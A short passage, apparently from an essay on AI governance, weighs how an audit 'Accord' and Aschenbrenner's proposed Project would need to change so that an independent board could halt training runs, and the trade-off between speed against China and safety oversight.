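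The Accord would need a law to make the audits compulsory and to let auditors take serious warnings to the government. Aschenbrenner's Project would need the most change. He wants a small group to be able to act quickly on secret information, and a board with the power to stop a training run would sometimes slow that group down. If he is right that the lead over China might be only a few months, such delays could be harmful. But he also wants to use part of the lead for safety, and without such a board, nobody outside the project's leadership could make it do so.
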